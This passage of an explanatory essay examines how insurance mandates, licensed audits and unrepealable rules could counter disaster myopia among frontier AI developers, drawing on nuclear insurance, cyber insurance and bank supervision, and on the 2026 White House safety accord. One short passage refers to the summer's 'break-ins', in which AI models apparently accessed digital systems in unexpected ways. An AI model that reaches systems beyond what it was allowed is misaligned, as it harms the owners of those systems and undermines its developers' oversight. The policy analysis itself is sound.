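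The common fund gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Suppose there are 100 plants, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a major accident, and every operator must pay $100 million after an accident at any of them. Each operator would then expect to pay about $10 million a year on average for accidents at the other 99 plants. Operators who treat the probability as zero would ignore this expected cost, but they would still have to pay their ordinary premiums.

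Nuclear insurers also check how careful their customers are. American Nuclear Insurers, a company that insurers set up jointly, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. Trout reports that serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90% and gives insurers much of the credit. The industry's own safety body, government regulators and decades of experience must have helped too, and their effects are hard to separate. Compulsory insurance did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened 22 years after the act.

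### Trout's proposal for AI

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes a similar requirement for frontier AI developers. He argues that the details would decide whether it did any good, and compares two versions:

| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms | A wide range, many of them small | Named catastrophes, which insurers may not exclude |
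| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only independent insurers with strong finances |

Trout favors the narrow version. Under the broad one, he expects insurers to compete for customers, exclude catastrophes if they can, and wait for losses before working out what to charge. The largest technology companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. An insurer that would owe $2 billion after a single catastrophe would have to study the danger in advance rather than wait for losses.

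Such an insurer is hard to find. People in the industry told Trout that a few large insurers might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects no offers much above $500 million. The leading developers could afford $2 billion of cover if anyone sold it, since at 10% it would cost $200 million a year.

Trout therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They would have to pay for one another's disasters, which would give them a reason to share safety research and watch for carelessness. They could also lend the mutual their engineers. If they refused to form one, the government could make insurance companies cover them jointly, probably at a higher price. American nuclear operators already use both arrangements.

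A mutual would help most if its members disagreed about the danger, because the more worried ones could insist on higher premiums for the rest. If all the developers made the same mistake, their mutual might make it too. Trout requires strong finances partly to stop members from pressing for premiums that are too low.

Even $2 billion is small compared with the disasters that developers describe. It would cover 1% of a $200 billion loss, and the insurer would have no more financial reason to prevent that loss than a $2 billion one. Trout replies that the precautions would probably be much the same beyond a certain level of damage. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* is less optimistic about harm large enough to bankrupt a developer, and proposes punitive damages, which courts can add to ordinary compensation. For this to work, courts would have to impose them after smaller accidents, since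 a bankrupt company could not pay them.

Insurance also needs liability rules to be effective. In its comments on California's AI policy, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI warns that insurance alone will probably not make companies pay for the harm they cause. If a developer would owe its victims nothing, neither would its liability insurer, which could then ignore the danger.

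### The objection from cyber insurance

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which precautions worked and reward companies that took them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that the market grew but did little to improve security, and that the same would probably happen with AI insurance.

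Their explanation is that cyber insurers could not tell which customers were careful. Most insurers relied on questionnaires, so a company could truthfully report that it used two-step logins even if it had forgotten to turn them on for some old accounts. Insurers then based prices mainly on a company's revenue and industry. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that insurers avoided more thorough checks partly for fear of losing customers to less demanding rivals. Some lawyers whom insurers hired after an attack also discouraged written findings that victims could use in court, which reduced liability but did not prevent further attacks.

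Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic precautions to require. Insurers could also test an AI model directly, which is much cheaper than testing a reactor to the point of failure.

He adds that even crude insurance pricing can slow a reckless industry. Suppose an insurer charges 1% of revenue, so a developer with $20 billion in revenue pays $200 million. As Schwarcz and Wolff object, a safety program that halves the risk would not lower the premium. But if the developer doubled its revenue by releasing its models more widely, the premium would double too, which discourages rapid expansion.

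Cyber insurance's record is stronger evidence against a broad requirement than against the narrow one. A single insurer covering a few developers could ask difficult questions without losing them to a rival. But nuclear insurers inspect plants that change slowly, while an AI insurer would have to judge new models every few months, and nobody has yet shown that an insurer can do this. The narrow requirement would still make someone outside the companies study catastrophes in detail, so it is a more promising remedy for inattention than for carelessness.

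Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require incident reports, tests and audits now. Congress waited until 2022 to pass a general law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, ten years after the meeting in Washington. Trout also wants better reporting, because insurers need the data.

### Rules that the firm cannot rewrite

Audits and tests matter more if someone has decided in advance what will happen after a bad result. A rule written soon after a shock, when concern is high, can keep precautions in place after that concern fades, but only if the people who have become less concerned cannot repeal it.

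Suppose the bank in the first section could prevent its whole loss from a shock by spending $12 million a year on a precaution. The precaution is worth $20 million a year, so the bank should keep it permanently. But if the managers are free to drop it, they will do so after about 24 years, when they start to treat the probability of a shock as zero.

If only a supervisor can repeal the rule, it will last as long as the supervisor stays worried. A supervisor whose estimate of the risk starts at the same level as the managers' but halves every twenty years instead of every ten would keep the rule for about 48 years. If the supervisor's concern fades as quickly as the managers' does, the rule will last no longer than if the managers could repeal it themselves.

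AI developers could weaken their promises to pause because they had written the promises themselves. Spain's banks had no such power over their reserves.

A firm can also follow a rule without becoming safer. Guttentag and Herring describe how American banks met new capital requirements in 1985 by selling their headquarters. Suppose a bank has recorded its building at $100 million, but the building is worth $400 million. Selling it adds $300 million to the bank's recorded capital, but the bank is no better able to bear a loss, because it has exchanged a building for cash of the same value. A bank that does raise more capital can cancel the benefit by taking larger risks.

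When the technology changes quickly, the response a rule sets in advance may no longer suit the danger. That is a good reason to let someone revise the rule, but not a reason to let the firm revise a rule it has to obey.

### Outside checks in late 2026

In September 2026, six companies signed an AI safety accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation built around independent audits and internal controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves."

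The accord set no dates at first. On December 3, the White House announced deadlines that it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
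| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

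According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." That closely describes the summer's break-ins. The companies are at least acting before a catastrophe, but they may be preparing for the kind of incident they have already had, like the retailer that planned for bird flu and then faced a different virus.

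Some states go further. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to have outside audits, and Illinois also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Allen points out that neither state licenses auditors, sets standards for their independence or attaches legal consequences to their findings. California requires large developers to disclose their risks and safeguards, but its law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

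Allen prefers auditors that hold a government license. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing idea, sponsored Allen's paper. Connecticut will license up to five auditors in a trial that begins in July 2027. Developers don't have to take part, but a good result can help them in court. A draft bill in Congress would make large frontier developers hire a licensed auditor within a year and again every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

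The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would still choose and pay their auditors. Before 2008, companies that issued securities could shop around for a generous credit rating, and developers might do the same with audits. Suppose each of five auditors has a 30% chance of missing a serious weakness, independently of the others. A developer that could try all five and publish only the most favorable result would have an 83% chance of finding at least one auditor who missed the weakness.

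Allen replies that a license gives the government power over auditors that it lacked over rating agencies, and that Connecticut's law and a bill in Ohio bar auditors' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These protections should reduce favoritism, but an auditor could still hope to win more business by being lenient. Having the regulator assign the auditor would address that problem more directly.

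### Regulators can forget too

An outside check helps only if the outsider takes the danger seriously. Guttentag and Herring warned in 1986 that supervisors are likely to share bankers' disaster myopia when optimism is widespread. Banks' exposure to individual countries was already very large when American supervisors began measuring it and confronting directors with the figures. Savings institutions came close to insolvency when interest rates jumped between 1978 and 1981, but their federal supervisor began developing a similar approach to interest-rate risk only in 1984.

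Capital rules followed the same pattern. After the debt crisis, regulators required banks to hold more capital against foreign loans, mostly loans to countries already in trouble. Guttentag and Herring knew of no attempt to require more capital from banks that depended on short-term funding, although they considered that dependence a serious danger too.

Supervisors may have judged the probability correctly and still delayed. Herring observes that they lose influence while lending and profits are growing, then gain a great deal once a crisis begins. A supervisor who saw the danger early might have lacked the power to act. Strict rules in one country can also put its banks at a disadvantage abroad, which gives a worried government a reason to wait for others to act.

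Guttentag and Herring still thought supervisors were better placed than banks to resist disaster myopia, provided they organized their work to do so. They wanted supervisors to have a formal procedure for identifying plausible shocks, and to limit how much a bank could lose in each. Such a procedure makes it part of someone's job to consider dangers that have not yet caused trouble.

AI regulators would find this harder than bank supervisors do. A bank supervisor can at least measure how much a bank has lent to one country, but nobody has an equally clear measure of how much damage an AI model could do. Most of the people who could develop such a measure work for the companies that need supervising.
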